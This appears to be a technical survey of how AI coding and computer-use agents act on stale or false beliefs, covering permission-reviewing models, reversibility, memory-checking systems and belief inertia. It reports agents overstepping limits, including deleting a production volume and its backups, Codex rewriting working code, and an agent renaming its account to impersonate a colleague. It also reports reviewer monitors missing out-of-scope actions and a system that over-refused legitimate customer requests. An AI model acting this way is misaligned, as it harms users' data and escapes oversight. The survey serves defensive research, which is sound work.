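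Claude Code has used a reviewing model by default on most individual and team plans since August 2026. In Anthropic's earlier test, the reviewer blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary tool calls but missed 17% of 52 real actions that went beyond what the user wanted. With so few cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewer had recognised the danger but wrongly accepted something the user had said as permission. For example, a request to clean up a proposed code change doesn't authorise overwriting the project's history. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that the reviewer blocked 89% of 1,053 plainly dangerous commands in a later test.

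An outside test gave far worse results. Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, ran three agents on tasks such as cancelling jobs and cleaning up old files. The reviewing models approved 54% of out-of-scope actions in Claude Code, 80% in Qwen Code and 93% in Codex. They also blocked 10% to 37% of in-scope actions. Stronger reviewing models didn't help. Claude Code missed fewer out-of-scope actions with one of them, but only because that model refused to give a verdict, which the harness treats as a block.

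Most of those misses are weak evidence about the reviewers' judgment, because in 132 of the 143 out-of-scope cases, the rule that the action broke appeared in neither the user's request nor the tool outputs. A typical request was to delete old files, with no mention that other people's files were off limits. When Yang and colleagues added one sentence stating the permitted scope, misses on the same actions fell to between 8% and 26%, and false blocks fell to 2 or 3%. Adding such a sentence is probably the easiest improvement a builder can make.

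In a common test across nine models, showing the reviewer the tools' outputs cut misses from 9% to 2% when the scope was stated, but did not reduce them when it was unstated. Tool outputs matter for catching false beliefs because they may be the only evidence that a "test" volume serves production. Anthropic withholds them from its reviewer so that text planted by an attacker cannot influence it. The company has since made an exception by showing the reviewer the current state of the repository before commands that could discard uncommitted work.

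The cost rule also shows how cautious any of these methods should be. Suppose an action has a chance *q* of being like the volume deletion above and is otherwise like the file renaming. A one-minute check then saves 90*q* + 0.09(1 − *q*) minutes on average, which is more than the minute it takes when *q* is above about 1%. A classifier that outputs only the most likely label is therefore poorly suited to this task, because it would exempt an action with a 40% chance of being irreversible.

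### Where the cost rule misleads

The rule needs a value for *p*, and the agent's own estimate is unreliable. An agent that has mistaken a production volume for a staging one will also think that mistake unlikely. In the volume example, skipping the check is right only if *p* is below 1 in 4,500. Being 95% confident that *p* is that low takes about 13,500 similar cases without an error. A better way to estimate *p* is to run the check on a random sample of actions, including ones where the agent seems sure, and count how often the check contradicts the agent. The count should separate fresh facts from old ones, because *p* rises as facts age.

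*The Agent Use of Agent Beings* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) goes further for command-line agents: "No confidence threshold alone is sufficient for destructive CLI actions." It proposes a harness that sorts commands into three groups. Read-only commands can run at once. Recoverable commands run if the agent's confidence exceeds a threshold. Destructive commands need a much higher confidence, the output of a trial run and a person's approval. The paper's reason is that a command such as `DROP TABLE` takes effect immediately and completely, usually without a confirmation from the system.

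This is a position paper with no experiment testing the gate, but the arithmetic above supports the gate where the loss is large. The gate is harder to defend for small losses, since deleting a scratch file is also destructive but hardly needs a person to check it. The gate also depends on sorting actions correctly, because a destructive command labeled "recoverable" would run on the agent's confidence alone.

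If an agent could ruin a company, *p* × *d* × *L* justifies almost any check, so the rule gives no point at which to stop checking. The rule also relies on averages, which are misleading for anyone who couldn't survive the bad case. It does give a stopping point when the loss is limited, as with the volume deletion. After one check is passed, the chance that the belief is false drops from 2% to about 0.2%. A second check with the same detection rate would save about 9 minutes on average, so it is still worth making, but a third would save only 0.9 minutes and isn't. This assumes that the checks fail independently, which two readings of the same dashboard would not. If nobody can put a limit on the loss, it makes more sense to impose one through narrower permissions or a separate backup, or to keep the action away from the agent altogether.

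The rule can also fail when an agent repeats a small action. Suppose a script deletes 1,000 files, each of which would take 5 minutes to recreate. A one-minute check isn't worthwhile for any single file. But if every deletion depends on the same belief, such as that the folder contains only copies, a single error destroys all 1,000 files. Recreating them would take 5,000 minutes, so the check saves 90 minutes on average. If each deletion depended on a separate belief, about 20 would go wrong and recreating those files would take 100 minutes, while checking every deletion would take 1,000. The harness should therefore apply the rule to each belief and all the actions that depend on it, not to each command.

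Harmless actions can also become dangerous in combination. Searching a mailbox and opening a web page are each harmless, but an agent that does both could leak private messages to a stranger. The Model Context Protocol's maintainers conclude that risk depends on the whole session, so a label on one tool can't express it.

### Making an action reversible

Instead of checking more often, a builder can reduce *L* by delaying deletion. Railway, for example, now keeps deleted volumes recoverable for 48 hours. A delay helps only if somebody notices the mistake in time. Suppose that noticing in time reduces the loss from 5,000 minutes to 5. If people notice nine mistakes in ten, the average loss is still about 505 minutes, and the one-minute check still saves about 9 minutes. The check stops saving time only when people catch about 99% of mistakes within the waiting period. A delay therefore works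 better alongside a check than in place of one, especially for data that nobody looks at from week to week.

Snapshots protect data only while they are kept. *Parallax* (2026) describes a harness that saves the affected resource before every file deletion, overwrite, configuration change or database write, so that it can be restored. In *Remediation*, Vanlightly recommends related methods from database engineering. A journal records each operation before it runs, versioned storage keeps every earlier copy, and an append-only log corrects an error by adding a new entry. Read-only backups help when everything else fails, provided the agent's credentials don't allow it to delete them. At PocketOS, the agent's credentials did allow this, and the backups were deleted.

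Restoring a snapshot is itself safe only if nothing worth keeping has changed since it was taken. *Can You Undo It?* tested this by letting a second person edit a file after the agent had edited it. Restoring the whole file erased the second person's work in every case. A merge meant to remove only the agent's edit kept that work when the two edits were in different paragraphs, and left the file unchanged when both had changed the same line.

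The standard undo for a Git commit failed in a similar way. After a colleague had added a later commit, moving the branch back by one commit removed the colleague's commit and left the agent's in place. Deleting a database table that the agent had created also deleted a row that someone had since added. An agent should therefore run an undo only if the current state still matches what it left behind, and otherwise stop and ask.

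An agent can postpone an irreversible step by drafting an email without sending it, or by running a cleanup script on a copy of the data and comparing the results. Both methods depend on beliefs that have proved false in practice. A trial copy has to be separate from the original, which the Windows mirror was not, and the agent has to be working in the copy when it thinks it is.

*POLAR* (Kang, Cho and colleagues, 2026) looks for a way to undo an action before the action runs. A person writes down which tools reverse which others and how completely, and the system gives each sequence of undo steps the score of its weakest step. It refuses any call with a score below 0.80. The paper also describes two earlier systems that act after something has gone wrong. SagaLLM prepares a compensating action for each step of a workflow and runs these actions in reverse order after a failure. STRATUS, which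 repairs cloud services, keeps a stack of executed actions that a separate agent can reverse.

The results are a reason for caution about blocking every action that has no known undo. Kang and colleagues tested POLAR with six models on simulated customer service for an airline, a shop and a telecom company. Average task scores rose in only 8 of the 18 combinations of model and company. Weaker models gained on airline tasks, but five of the six models did worse in the shop, probably because POLAR refused returns and exchanges that customers had asked for. In a separate airline test, a version that knew almost no undo steps, and so refused nearly every change, improved scores about as much as the full system. The experiments therefore do not show that searching for an undo works better than simply refusing. Kang and colleagues also measured completed tasks rather than prevented harm, and never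 ran the undo steps to see whether they worked.

Who carries out the recovery also matters. Vanlightly doubts that an agent should repair damage caused by its own false beliefs, because it would base the repair on the same beliefs. His main example is Gemini CLI, which tried to recover Gupta's files by looking in a folder that had never existed.

Rewinding an agent can give it a false belief. *Revisable by Design* points out that a harness can always restore an agent's context to an earlier point, but can only partly restore the outside world. If it rewinds the shopping agent to before the cancellation without reinstating order 4418, the agent will believe the order is still active. A harness that restores an earlier context should therefore tell the agent which outside effects remain.

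### Effects that no undo can reach

A snapshot can restore only what its owner controls. Vanlightly notes that nobody can unread an email. *Can You Undo It?* puts any deliberate disclosure to outsiders in R4, even when the sender can delete the stored message, because deleting it doesn't remove what the reader has learned. The same applies once other people or programs have acted on wrong information, such as by making a trade or shipping a parcel.

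For these effects, the harness can still hold an outgoing message for a few minutes so that it can be cancelled. Once the message is sent, the only protection is whatever the agent or harness checked beforehand. *Parallax* relies on snapshots for local changes but recommends requiring a person's approval before any irreversible action that affects an outside system.

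## Checking facts carried over from earlier work

Agents often base irreversible actions on facts they did not observe in the current session. These facts may come from a runbook (written instructions for a routine operation), a project's instruction file, or a note the agent saved last month. Carrying facts over means the agent doesn't have to rediscover them for every task, but these facts have also had the most time to go stale.

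### How a stored note becomes a premise

The harness looks up stored records that seem relevant to the task and adds them to the prompt, and the model plans from them much as it would from a fresh observation. If a record lists `db-2` as a standby database that is safe to restart, the agent may put `db-2` into a restart command without checking. Most lookups select records by topic, so this record is just as likely to be retrieved after `db-2` has become the live database.

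A record from a trustworthy source can still be out of date, for example if the databases it describes have swapped roles since a careful engineer wrote it. StateWise, which Peng and colleagues built to check stored records before an action, therefore treats a record as defective if its value no longer matches the facts or if it doesn't apply to the current task.

Some notes also have more authority with the model than the evidence against them. Claude Code and Codex put a project's instruction file in the prompt as instructions, whereas the project's code arrives as tool output, which developers train models to rank lower. Xu and Wu (2026), in *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents*, built 40 small Python projects in which the instruction file specified one convention and all the existing code used another. In 160 ordinary runs, the agents followed the outdated file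 in 90.1% of their choices. Claude Code pointed out the conflict in 79 of its 80 runs but usually followed the file anyway. Codex changed working code to match the outdated file in 20 of its 80 runs, breaking the project's tests in 17 of them.

Xu and Wu then added one sentence to the user's instruction file, telling the agent to follow the existing code when it disagrees with the documentation and to report each disagreement. The share of choices that matched the code rose from 4.2% to 91.4%, and no agent rewrote existing code. This fix is easy to apply, but the file was the outdated source in every project. If a team had just adopted a new rule and not yet changed its code, the same sentence would probably make the agent follow the old convention. The sentence also helps only when the agent can see the contrary evidence, which it may not be able to do when the document is a runbook about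 a remote server.

An ordinary script can detect some outdated documents. *Codified Context* (2026) describes one that runs at the start of each session and uses a map of which documents describe which source files. If recent commits changed the files but nobody updated the matching document, the script warns the agent. The document may still be correct, but the agent knows which one to check.

### What one wrong record does

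Peng and colleagues looked for this kind of failure in 100 recorded sessions between coding agents and real users. A model searched for chains with an earlier fact, a later action that depended on it, evidence against the fact, and a visible consequence. It proposed 60 chains, and 40 remained after a check of the cited messages and their order. The consequences included failed tasks, corrections by the user and unsafe changes. These 40 chains are unproven candidates, and most came from one family of agents. They show that the problem occurs in real work but don't give a reliable rate.

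To measure the effect, Peng and colleagues built 150 executable coding cases, 125 that required an action and 25 that required the agent to stop safely. They ran each case with a correct record, with that record corrupted, and with it removed, keeping the other records and the task the same. They also ran the cases with the corrupted record and StateWise switched on.

| Condition | Correct and safe outcomes | Required actions completed | Runs with an unsafe action |
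|---|---|---|---|
| Correct record | 80.7% | 76.8% | 0% |
| Corrupted record | 38.7% | 27.2% | 42.7% |
| Record removed | 45.3% | 35.2% | 9.3% |
| Corrupted record, with StateWise | 93.3% | 92.8% | 0% |

Corrupting a single record more than halved the share of correct outcomes and caused unsafe actions in 64 of the 150 runs. The percentages imply that the agent still stopped in 24 of the 25 cases where it should have, so nearly all the unsafe actions came from tasks it was supposed to do but did wrongly. A safeguard that checks only whether a task is acceptable would miss them.

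Removing the record prevented most of the unsafe actions, but the agent still failed more than half the cases because it had also lost information it needed. Forgetting can help more when acting on a wrong memory is directly dangerous. In a simulated world with deadly squares, *When Memory Lies* (2026) found that an agent using GPT-4o died in 74.4% of runs when it trusted stale memories and in 28.0% when it had no memories. It also succeeded twice as often without them, but its success rate was still only 28.8%, so deleting old notes is a stopgap.

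StateWise did better with a corrupted record than the plain agent did with a correct one, so part of its advantage must come from something other than restoring the right value, perhaps the fresh evidence its checks gave the planner. It took no unsafe actions in 150 runs, which is encouraging, but the true rate could still be up to about 2%.

### How StateWise checks a protected branch

The agent stored `branch_is_protected = false`, but the branch later became protected. The agent then proposes a force push, which would overwrite the branch's history. StateWise intervenes after the proposal and before the command runs.

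It starts by finding the records that the proposal depends on. It collects those linked to the command's target, arguments, policy or environment, then applies the test for decision-critical records to each. For a record *r*, the test is

Δ(*r*) = dist(*a*, *P*(*T*, *I*_r(*S*))),

where *a* is the original action, *S* is the set of retrieved records, *I*_r(*S*) is the same set with only *r* removed or changed, and *P*(*T*, ·) is the model's plan for task *T*. The function "dist" compares the two actions' operation, target, arguments, scope and risk. If the agent switches to a pull request when the record describes the branch as protected, Δ is above zero and the record needs checking. A note about the style of commit messages would leave the force push unchanged, so it can wait.

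StateWise also requires the record to fit the command, so a note about another repository's branch doesn't count. If the test is inconclusive but the record is closely linked to a consequential action, StateWise checks the record anyway.

How StateWise checks a fact depends on who or what can settle it. A read-only query can show whether the branch is protected but not whether the developer wants the shared history rewritten, so StateWise would ask the developer that specific question. After these checks, it marks each record as valid, defective or unresolved.

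In this case the query shows that the branch is protected. StateWise changes the stored value to `true` for that branch only and keeps the old value with the evidence against it. The model then plans again from the corrected store and proposes a pull request. A separate check compares this proposal with the verified facts, fixed safety rules and the agent's permissions. If the proposal fails this check or a necessary record remains unresolved, StateWise stops without acting.

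This procedure can repair only beliefs based on stored records. The agent that deleted PocketOS's volume apparently guessed that it was used only for staging. If so, StateWise would have had no record to remove or correct.

### How much each step contributes

Peng and colleagues removed one part of StateWise at a time and reran the same 150 cases. Correct outcomes fell from 93.3% to about 15% without the step that verifies records and to about 17% without the repair step, both below the 38.7% that the agent achieved with no help. Neither version completed any task that required an action, presumably because the remaining steps kept blocking actions whose premises they couldn't settle. The drops therefore overstate how much verification or repair would help an agent that doesn't block actions this way.

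Removing the search for influential records also switched off the later repairs, so correct outcomes fell to 40%, close to the unaided agent's result. Removing the step that ties evidence to the right type of record and scope lowered them to 66%. A simpler version that omits this step could give a correct answer about the wrong branch, which can be as harmful as no answer. Removing either the second plan or the final check reduced correct outcomes by only four cases, too few to be statistically significant. The final check might still be worth keeping to catch rare errors that 150 cases wouldn't reveal.

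Repairing the stored record matters most when an agent works through several tasks. If a safeguard blocks a force push but leaves the false record in place, the agent may propose another one later. Peng and colleagues ran 32 sequences of four tasks, clearing the conversation and workspace after each task but keeping the stored records. Starting from a corrupted record, StateWise completed 92.7% of the later tasks correctly and safely, compared with 91.7% for an agent that had a correct record from the start. Without a repair, the agent with the corrupted record completed 1%. In 29 of the 32 sequences, StateWise got all three later tasks right.

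StateWise also worked when the stored value was right but the evidence for it was defective, with 88.0% correct outcomes on a separate set of cases. On 20 further cases, its rate of correct outcomes ranged from 80.0% to 94.4% across four planning models.

The tests were easier than real deployments. Each case had one defective record, and simulated developers answered the questions. Real stores may contain several wrong records that support each other, and a real developer may give an outdated answer. Someone also has to declare in advance which parts of each command depend on which kinds of record, and supply a read-only way to check them. That is reasonable for Git branches and installed software, but harder for an outside service that offers no reliable query.

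### Why a reminder to refresh is not enough

A much simpler approach is to tell the agent to inspect the current workspace and refresh its information before acting. Peng and colleagues tested this on a second set of 150 cases, of which 105 required an action and 45 required the agent to stop. The agent refreshed something in 105 of the 150 runs. It reached the correct outcome in 42.0% of all runs and took an unsafe action in 15.3%. On the same set, StateWise reached the correct outcome in 88.7% of runs and took no unsafe actions. These results can't be compared directly with those in the table above.

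The agent chose when to refresh and what to check. An agent that believes a branch is unprotected has little reason to check its protection, so it may use the refresh to list files instead. Skipped refreshes can't explain all 87 failures. Only 45 runs had no refresh, so the agent had refreshed something in at least 42 of the failed runs.

Feedback from tools didn't solve the problem either. CRITIC, an earlier method in which a model uses tools to criticise and correct its own output, achieved 48.0% correct outcomes on this second set and took unsafe actions in 28.0% of runs. Asking for approval prevented unsafe actions on the primary set but left most tasks undone. A harness should therefore name the specific record to check and make sure the result reaches the new plan, as StateWise does.

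### Memories that become false by implication

The branch record directly contradicts the current branch setting, but often no single message contradicts an outdated memory. Suppose the agent has stored that `db-2` is a standby database, and a colleague later writes, "We shut down `db-1` for good this morning." The message doesn't mention `db-2`, but it suggests that `db-2` is now the live database and is no longer safe to restart.

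In *STALE*, Chao, Bai and colleagues (2026) tested whether models notice such implications in everyday conversations. They built 400 scenarios and hid the old and new information in histories of up to 150,000 tokens (short pieces of text, often parts of words). In half the scenarios, both pieces of information concern the same fact, as when a user who lived in Seattle later sets up utilities for a new flat in Portland. In the rest, a change to one fact undermines another. For example, if a user who cycles to work breaks a leg, the assistant should stop planning cycling commutes.

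Each scenario came with three questions: a direct question about whether the old fact still held, a question that took the old fact for granted, and a request for help with a task that depended on the new situation. In the cycling case, these might be a question about whether the user still cycles to work, a request for a bicycle maintenance plan based on daily riding, and a request for a commuting plan.

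The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, answered 55.2% of the questions correctly. When both pieces of information concerned the same fact, it recognised the change in 92% of direct questions but rejected the false assumption in only 30% of questions that contained one. When the change had to carry over from one fact to another, those figures fell to 69% and 14%. An operator's request can also contain a false assumption, as when "Restart the standby, `db-2`" refers to a role that `db-2` no longer has. A model that would answer a direct question about `db-2` correctly might still carry out the request.

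Finding the new information often didn't help. Chao and colleagues examined LightMem, a memory system that used GPT-4o-mini, and found that it retrieved the new evidence for 67.8% of the practical requests. Even with that evidence, it failed 78.6% of the time. When new information arrived, the system's search often found the old memory too, but it marked only 3.3% of those old memories for an update. The rest stayed in memory alongside the new information.

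Leaving both the old and new versions of a fact in the prompt can itself cause errors. In *When Retrieval Is Not Enough*, Poikarayil, Babu and colleagues (2026) gave models four numbered statements and told them that higher numbers replaced lower ones. When the prompt contained the latest fact and three unrelated statements, two open-weight models answered all 74 questions correctly. When the obsolete version replaced one of the unrelated statements, accuracy fell to 44.6% for Qwen2.5 and 87.8% for the larger Qwen3. The obsolete facts often matched common knowledge and the new ones contradicted it, which probably made the models more likely to choose the old versions. Still, the result is a good reason for a harness to keep superseded records out of ordinary prompts.

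Chao and colleagues built CUPMem, a system that responds to new information by searching for old memories it might affect and marking each as current, stale, replaced or unknown. With GPT-4o-mini, CUPMem raised the overall score from 8.7% to 68.0%. Most of the gain came from recognising changes and rejecting false assumptions. It handled only 32% to 43% of the practical requests correctly, so marking the old memory as stale didn't ensure that the model used the new one.

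STALE tested models from early 2026 or before, so its scores probably understate what current models can do. Its tests used conversations about daily life rather than commands to servers. An agent that only searches for direct contradictions won't find every stale record.

### Tracking which memories depend on which

One stale fact can undermine a chain of conclusions. An agent may note that `db-2` is a standby, infer from this that restarting it is harmless, and then plan maintenance for Friday on that basis. Correcting only the first note leaves the plan in place. Since the 1970s, programs called truth maintenance systems have stored the reasons for each belief so that they can withdraw a conclusion when its reasons fail. This is harder for language-model agents because their reasons are scattered through ordinary text.

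*A State Change Is Local, Its Consequences Are Not* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) introduces StateGraph to find these links. StateGraph first proposes pairs of memories that may be connected, such as ones about the same task or ones joined by "because". A model then assesses whether the second memory would still hold if the first were no longer valid and everything else stayed the same. If it would not, the link is strict. If the first memory only adds some support, the link is weak.

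When a fact changes, StateGraph follows these links. It withdraws a memory only if a strict link has failed and no independent evidence supports the memory, and it marks weakly linked memories as uncertain. In the example, the restart plan could still be valid after `db-2` lost its standby role if a recent message confirmed that another server now handles all traffic. Withdrawing everything connected to `db-2` would discard that plan even though it was still sound.

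On 50 cases written by the researchers, StateGraph scored 82.7 out of 100 for identifying affected memories one link away and 75.1 for those at least three links away. The researchers' own version of CUPMem scored 75.8 and 49.1. The score penalises both missed memories and false alarms. Skipping the question about each link raised the rate of wrongly withdrawn memories from 5.2% to 19.0%.

This evidence is preliminary. Each depth had only 10 to 15 cases, and the researchers ran no significance tests and didn't record how many runs they made. The initial search also found only 62.5% of the true links, and StateGraph can't withdraw a plan if the search missed the link to what the plan depended on.

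Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PACMI*, supplied the correct links by hand and tested how much following them helps. Their system made 3 errors in 300 answers with the links and 11 without them, a difference that could be due to chance. Each case had only six old memories, so the model could usually see the new evidence anyway. Following links might matter more in a large store, which this experiment didn't test.

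The same study gives clearer evidence against overwriting old records. A method that rewrote memories in place correctly answered only 42% of questions about the past, while the system that kept and marked old versions correctly answered all of them. An agent needs that history to explain why it acted or to restore an earlier configuration, so a harness should keep the old version but stop treating it as current.

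Checking every new message against old memories takes a lot of computation. In *MEME* (2026), the largest improvement came from having a strong model write the consequences of each change into memory as soon as the change arrived, but this used about 23 times as many tokens as the baseline and left some errors. Agents can instead check memories only when they return to a task. *TRACE* (Xiong, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested this with agents that rejoined a team after the shared plan had changed. Its check raised scores by 18.5 to 27.5 points over the best alternative in its main comparison when the change undermined an old memory by implication, but gave no consistent gain when a message explicitly replaced the old fact. On a smaller set, CUPMem was more accurate than *TRACE*'s check (80.6% against 58.9%) but used four times as many tokens.

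Dependency tracking also needs new evidence to trigger it. If somebody protects a branch and no message or observation of the change reaches the agent, StateGraph will not re-evaluate the branch record. The harness then has to decide whether to use an action to check the record, based on its age and how often it is likely to change.

### Spending a limited number of checks

Agents can choose poorly which facts to check when they can check only a few. Nakayashiki (2026), in *When Stale Constraints Go Unchecked*, gave models six short memories and let them look up the sources of two before making a business decision. One memory contained a warning against repeating a discount, but a newer record had withdrawn it. In the main run, models looked up the warning's source only about a fifth of the time. When the warning was out of date, they followed it in 77.3% of decisions. Using one of the two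 lookups on that source raised correct decisions from 34 to 145 out of 150.

Showing the date of the latest source record beside each memory did little to change which memories the models checked. But in a follow-up experiment, telling the models to prioritize memories that state a limit on an action they are considering worked about as well as choosing the critical source for them. This instruction suits stale prohibitions, which lead to missed opportunities. Stale permissions, such as an outdated record that a branch is unprotected, are often more dangerous, and the instruction could steer checks away from them.

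Wu, Ding and Huang (2026), in *ERRAND*, leave the choice to a formula instead. Let *q* be the probability that a stored fact is no longer true. Suppose true facts become false at a rate λ and false ones become true again at a rate μ. Then *q* changes at the rate λ(1 − *q*) − μ*q*, and if the agent sees no new evidence for a time Δ,

*q*(*t* + Δ) = *q*∞ + (*q*(*t*) − *q*∞)e^(−κΔ),

where κ = λ + μ and *q*∞ = λ/κ. Suspicion moves toward the limit *q*∞, quickly at first and then more slowly. The limit is below 1 because a fact that has changed may change back.

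Suppose the agent has just confirmed that `db-2` is a standby, so *q* = 0. The flip-out rate λ is 0.02 per hour and the flip-back rate μ is 0.005 per hour. Then κ = 0.025 and *q*∞ = 0.02/0.025 = 0.8. After ten hours,

*q* = 0.8 + (0 − 0.8)e^(−0.25) ≈ 0.18.

The chance that a fact is stale is about 0.36 a day after it was last confirmed and about 0.73 after 100 hours. Confirming the fact again resets that chance to zero. If an action depends on two such facts that change independently, the chance that at least one is stale after ten hours is about a third.

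The most suspicious record isn't always the best one to check. Let ℓ be the loss from using a stale record and *g* the benefit lost by setting aside one that is still good. ERRAND values an answer at

min{*q*ℓ, (1 − *q*)*g*}.

If ℓ is 40 minutes and *g* is 10 minutes, a check is worth about 7 minutes at *q* = 0.18 and 8 minutes at *q* = 0.2, where its value peaks. At *q* = 0.8 it's worth only 2 minutes, because the record is probably wrong and the agent should stop relying on it anyway. ERRAND then accounts for how often the agent uses the record, how long the answer will stay useful and how many actions the check takes. It runs the check only if the value per action exceeds a threshold that rises when the budget is tight. ERRAND also uses evidence from ordinary tasks that happen to test a record, which requires no extra actions.

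Wu and colleagues tested this in a simulated world where paths closed, settings changed and prices moved without notice. An agent using the small model Qwen3-8B started with 26 stored items. Without checking, it succeeded on 85.8% of the steps that relied on an item that was still true, and on 6.3% of those that relied on an item that had changed. With at most 12 checking actions per 100 steps, ERRAND achieved 71.9% success overall. Under the same limit, checking eagerly without weighing the value of each check achieved 61.9%. Never checking achieved 51.1%.

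More checking didn't make up for poor choices about what to check. With no limit, ERRAND spent 11.0% of its steps on checks, while the eager method spent 70.7% and still finished 4.5 points behind ERRAND's result under the limit. The estimates of *q* mattered most, since replacing them with poorly calibrated ones lowered performance by 13 points. Fixed schedules based on published rates of change worked about as well as ERRAND while those rates were accurate, but their success rate fell from 68.3% to 46.7% when the real rates differed. Builders therefore need to log how often checks contradict stored records for each kind of fact, and update the rates.

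A failed step in this experiment lost some progress but destroyed no data. When a mistake would do more damage, the agent should check at a much lower level of suspicion. Suppose restarting `db-2` by mistake would take 5,000 minutes to recover from, and holding back a correct restart would waste 20. The agent should then rely on the record without a check only while *q* is below 20/5,020, or about 0.4%. At the rates above, *q* passes that level about 12 minutes after the last confirmation. If the agent were only reading a log, it could safely use the same record unchecked for much longer. *When Is a Memory Safe Enough to Act On?* (Wang, Wang et al., 2026) makes the same point with a remembered delivery address, which may be good enough for routine documents but worth confirming before the agent ships something valuable.

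## When new evidence does not change the agent's belief

Even a well-chosen check is useless if the agent ignores the result. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent in a simulated software company that had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where some code was stored. The agent, which was logged in to the company chat as an administrator, renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else, and spent the remaining 81 turns waiting for a reply. Two of its observations had contained evidence of the mistake, so looking at the chat again would probably not have helped.

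### How a belief survives the evidence against it

In *Seeing Isn't Believing*, the household study, Wang and colleagues measured when such a false belief forms. They collected 100 cases in which an agent's reasoning ignored what it had just observed in ALFWorld, a text-based household simulator. Some of the agents had learned by imitating recordings of expert runs, and others by reinforcement learning, which rewards completed tasks. For each case, the researchers asked the model a yes-or-no question about the fact it had missed. They asked it three times: before the action, after the action but before its result, and after the result.

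As before, the probed belief β is positive when the model leans toward "yes". To score whether the model leans the right way, the researchers multiply β by *y*, which is +1 if the true answer is "yes" and −1 if it is "no":

*A* = *y* × β(*h*, *q*).

A positive *A* means that the belief is correct, and its distance from zero is a rough measure of confidence.

Wang and colleagues found that both kinds of agent adopted the outcome they expected and largely kept that belief after seeing the real outcome, a pattern the researchers call belief inertia. Suppose an agent tries to open a locked drawer. Beforehand, it has no strong view on whether the drawer is open. Once it has issued the command, it leans strongly toward "open" before any result arrives. When the simulator then reports that the drawer is locked, the agent leans toward "open" only a little less. In both kinds of agent, *A* started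 near zero, became strongly negative after the action, and rose only slightly after the result.

The researchers chose these cases because the agents had ignored the evidence, so the probes help explain why agents do this but can't show how often it happens. Long prompts weren't the main cause. When the researchers cut the history to the last two turns, which included the contradicting observation, 95% of the cases still showed inertia.

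The probe's answers usually matched what the agent wrote in its next piece of reasoning (96% of the time when that reasoning implied "no" and 92% when it implied "yes"). A stronger test added a description of the true state to the history. This made *A* positive and clearly raised the success rate, so the agents could use the fact once they had accepted it. The description may also have given them more information than the observation they had ignored.

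Wang and colleagues' remedy is Estimate-Verify-Update. Before choosing its next action, the agent writes what it expected the last action to do, compares that with the new observation, and rewrites a short summary of its surroundings. The summary then replaces most of the history in the prompt. On the same 100 cases, *A* became positive, and most of the improvement came when the agent rewrote the summary.

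The gains depended on whether the model had been trained to use the method. Small trained models with 1.7 and 3 billion parameters succeeded on about 10 percentage points more tasks on average. The larger DeepSeek V3.2, which only received new instructions, gained about 3 points. When that model already reasoned before every action, as most agents do, the gains ranged from 0.7 points (one task out of 140) to 3.1 points. A builder who can change only the prompt should therefore expect a small improvement.

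With the 3-billion-parameter model, the method reduced the average number of tokens per task from 1,213 to 893 because the summary was shorter than the history. DeepSeek succeeded on 46.3% of tasks when told to reflect several times and on 49.8% with Estimate-Verify-Update, which used fewer reasoning tokens.

One weakness is that the agent writes its "expectation" when the new observation is already in the prompt, so the observation can influence what it writes. Writing the expectation before acting avoids this.

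*LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (2026) found the opposite of inertia in models that searched for promising candidates over several rounds of experiments. The models overreacted to new data and mostly overwrote their prior beliefs at the first update. Telling an agent to trust its latest observation is therefore risky, since it might abandon a well-supported belief because one page was slow to load.

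### When the screenshot and the page structure disagree

An agent can also receive the old and new versions of a fact in the same observation. If it gets both a screenshot and the page's structure, the page may change between the two captures. *Do GUI Agents Believe Their Eyes?* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models believe the screenshot or the structure. Of its 735 test items, 30 were controls with plainly visible elements, and the rest belonged to five families of conflict. The researchers created the conflicts in three families by editing only the structure, and the other two families used conflicts that were already there.

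| Family | Error in the structure | Answers that followed the structure |
|---|---|---|
| Web text, edited | A different string from the same page replaces the displayed text | 41–79% |
| Mobile controls, edited | An icon, image or switch appears as a text label | About 2–20% for five models, about 60% for two |
| Desktop graphics, edited | An icon appears as a text label, or the reverse | About 23–98% |
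| Mobile ghosts, unedited | The structure lists an element that is not on the screen | 19–99% |
| Live websites, unedited | The structure holds an outdated value or a differently worded description | 38–88% for outdated values, at most 8% for descriptions |

The correct answer was always the value a person would see on the screen. Models chose from a fixed set of options, and a program checked whether each choice matched the value on the screen or the one in the structure, so no other model had to judge the answers. The researchers also asked each question with the screenshot alone, to distinguish a model that can't read the screen from one that reads it correctly but answers from the structure when given both.

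In the web-text family, all seven models answered 85% to 93% of questions correctly from the screenshot alone. When they also received the edited structure, they switched to its value in 30% to 75% of the cases they had read correctly. People who saw both sources followed the wrong structure only 3% of the time. One model had mostly been copying the conflicting string. When the researchers erased that string from the input, 63% of the answers that had followed the structure went back to the value on the screen. Erasing the same amount of other text changed only 3%.

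The outdated values on live websites most closely resemble the problem a deployed agent faces. They came from tickers, clocks and counters that changed after the program had saved the page's structure but before it took the screenshot. Only 42 of these cases, from 11 sites, were clear enough to score, so the range of 38% to 88% is imprecise. The four models tested on them were open-weight, with 7 to 30 billion parameters, and stronger models may do better. But size alone didn't solve the problem, since the 30-billion-parameter model followed outdated text twice as often as an earlier 7-billion-parameter model from the same company.

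Removing the structure and having the agent click by coordinates can reduce the influence of edited text, but it can also make the agent less accurate. On Android screens, one 7-billion-parameter model followed the wrong structure in 11% of cases when it gave coordinates, 64% when it gave an element's ID and 98% when it gave a text label. When nothing conflicted, however, it chose the wrong place 43% of the time with coordinates, compared with 12% for IDs and 2% for labels. Structure also helps when the screen is hard to read. After the researchers blurred the target, accuracy fell to about chance, and adding a correct structure raised it to between 95% and 100%.

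When GPT-5.4 was answering questions, telling it that the screenshot was authoritative cut its rate of switching to the structure from 51% to 5%. A similar instruction barely affected four open-weight models that had to choose an element to click from a list. They still clicked the wrong one in 92% to 97% of conflicts.

A better safeguard is to crop the screenshot around the proposed target and ask a model whether the crop shows what the agent means to click. Zhang, Chen and colleagues tested two versions. The first refused to act if the crop didn't match, which cut wrong clicks caused by edited text from 93–98% to 22–38% but blocked most of the conflicted actions and left the tasks unfinished. The second searched the screen for a better match and completed more tasks, though errors still occurred in 56–75% of these cases. Refusing is the better choice before an irreversible action, while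 searching is reasonable when a wrong click would do no harm.

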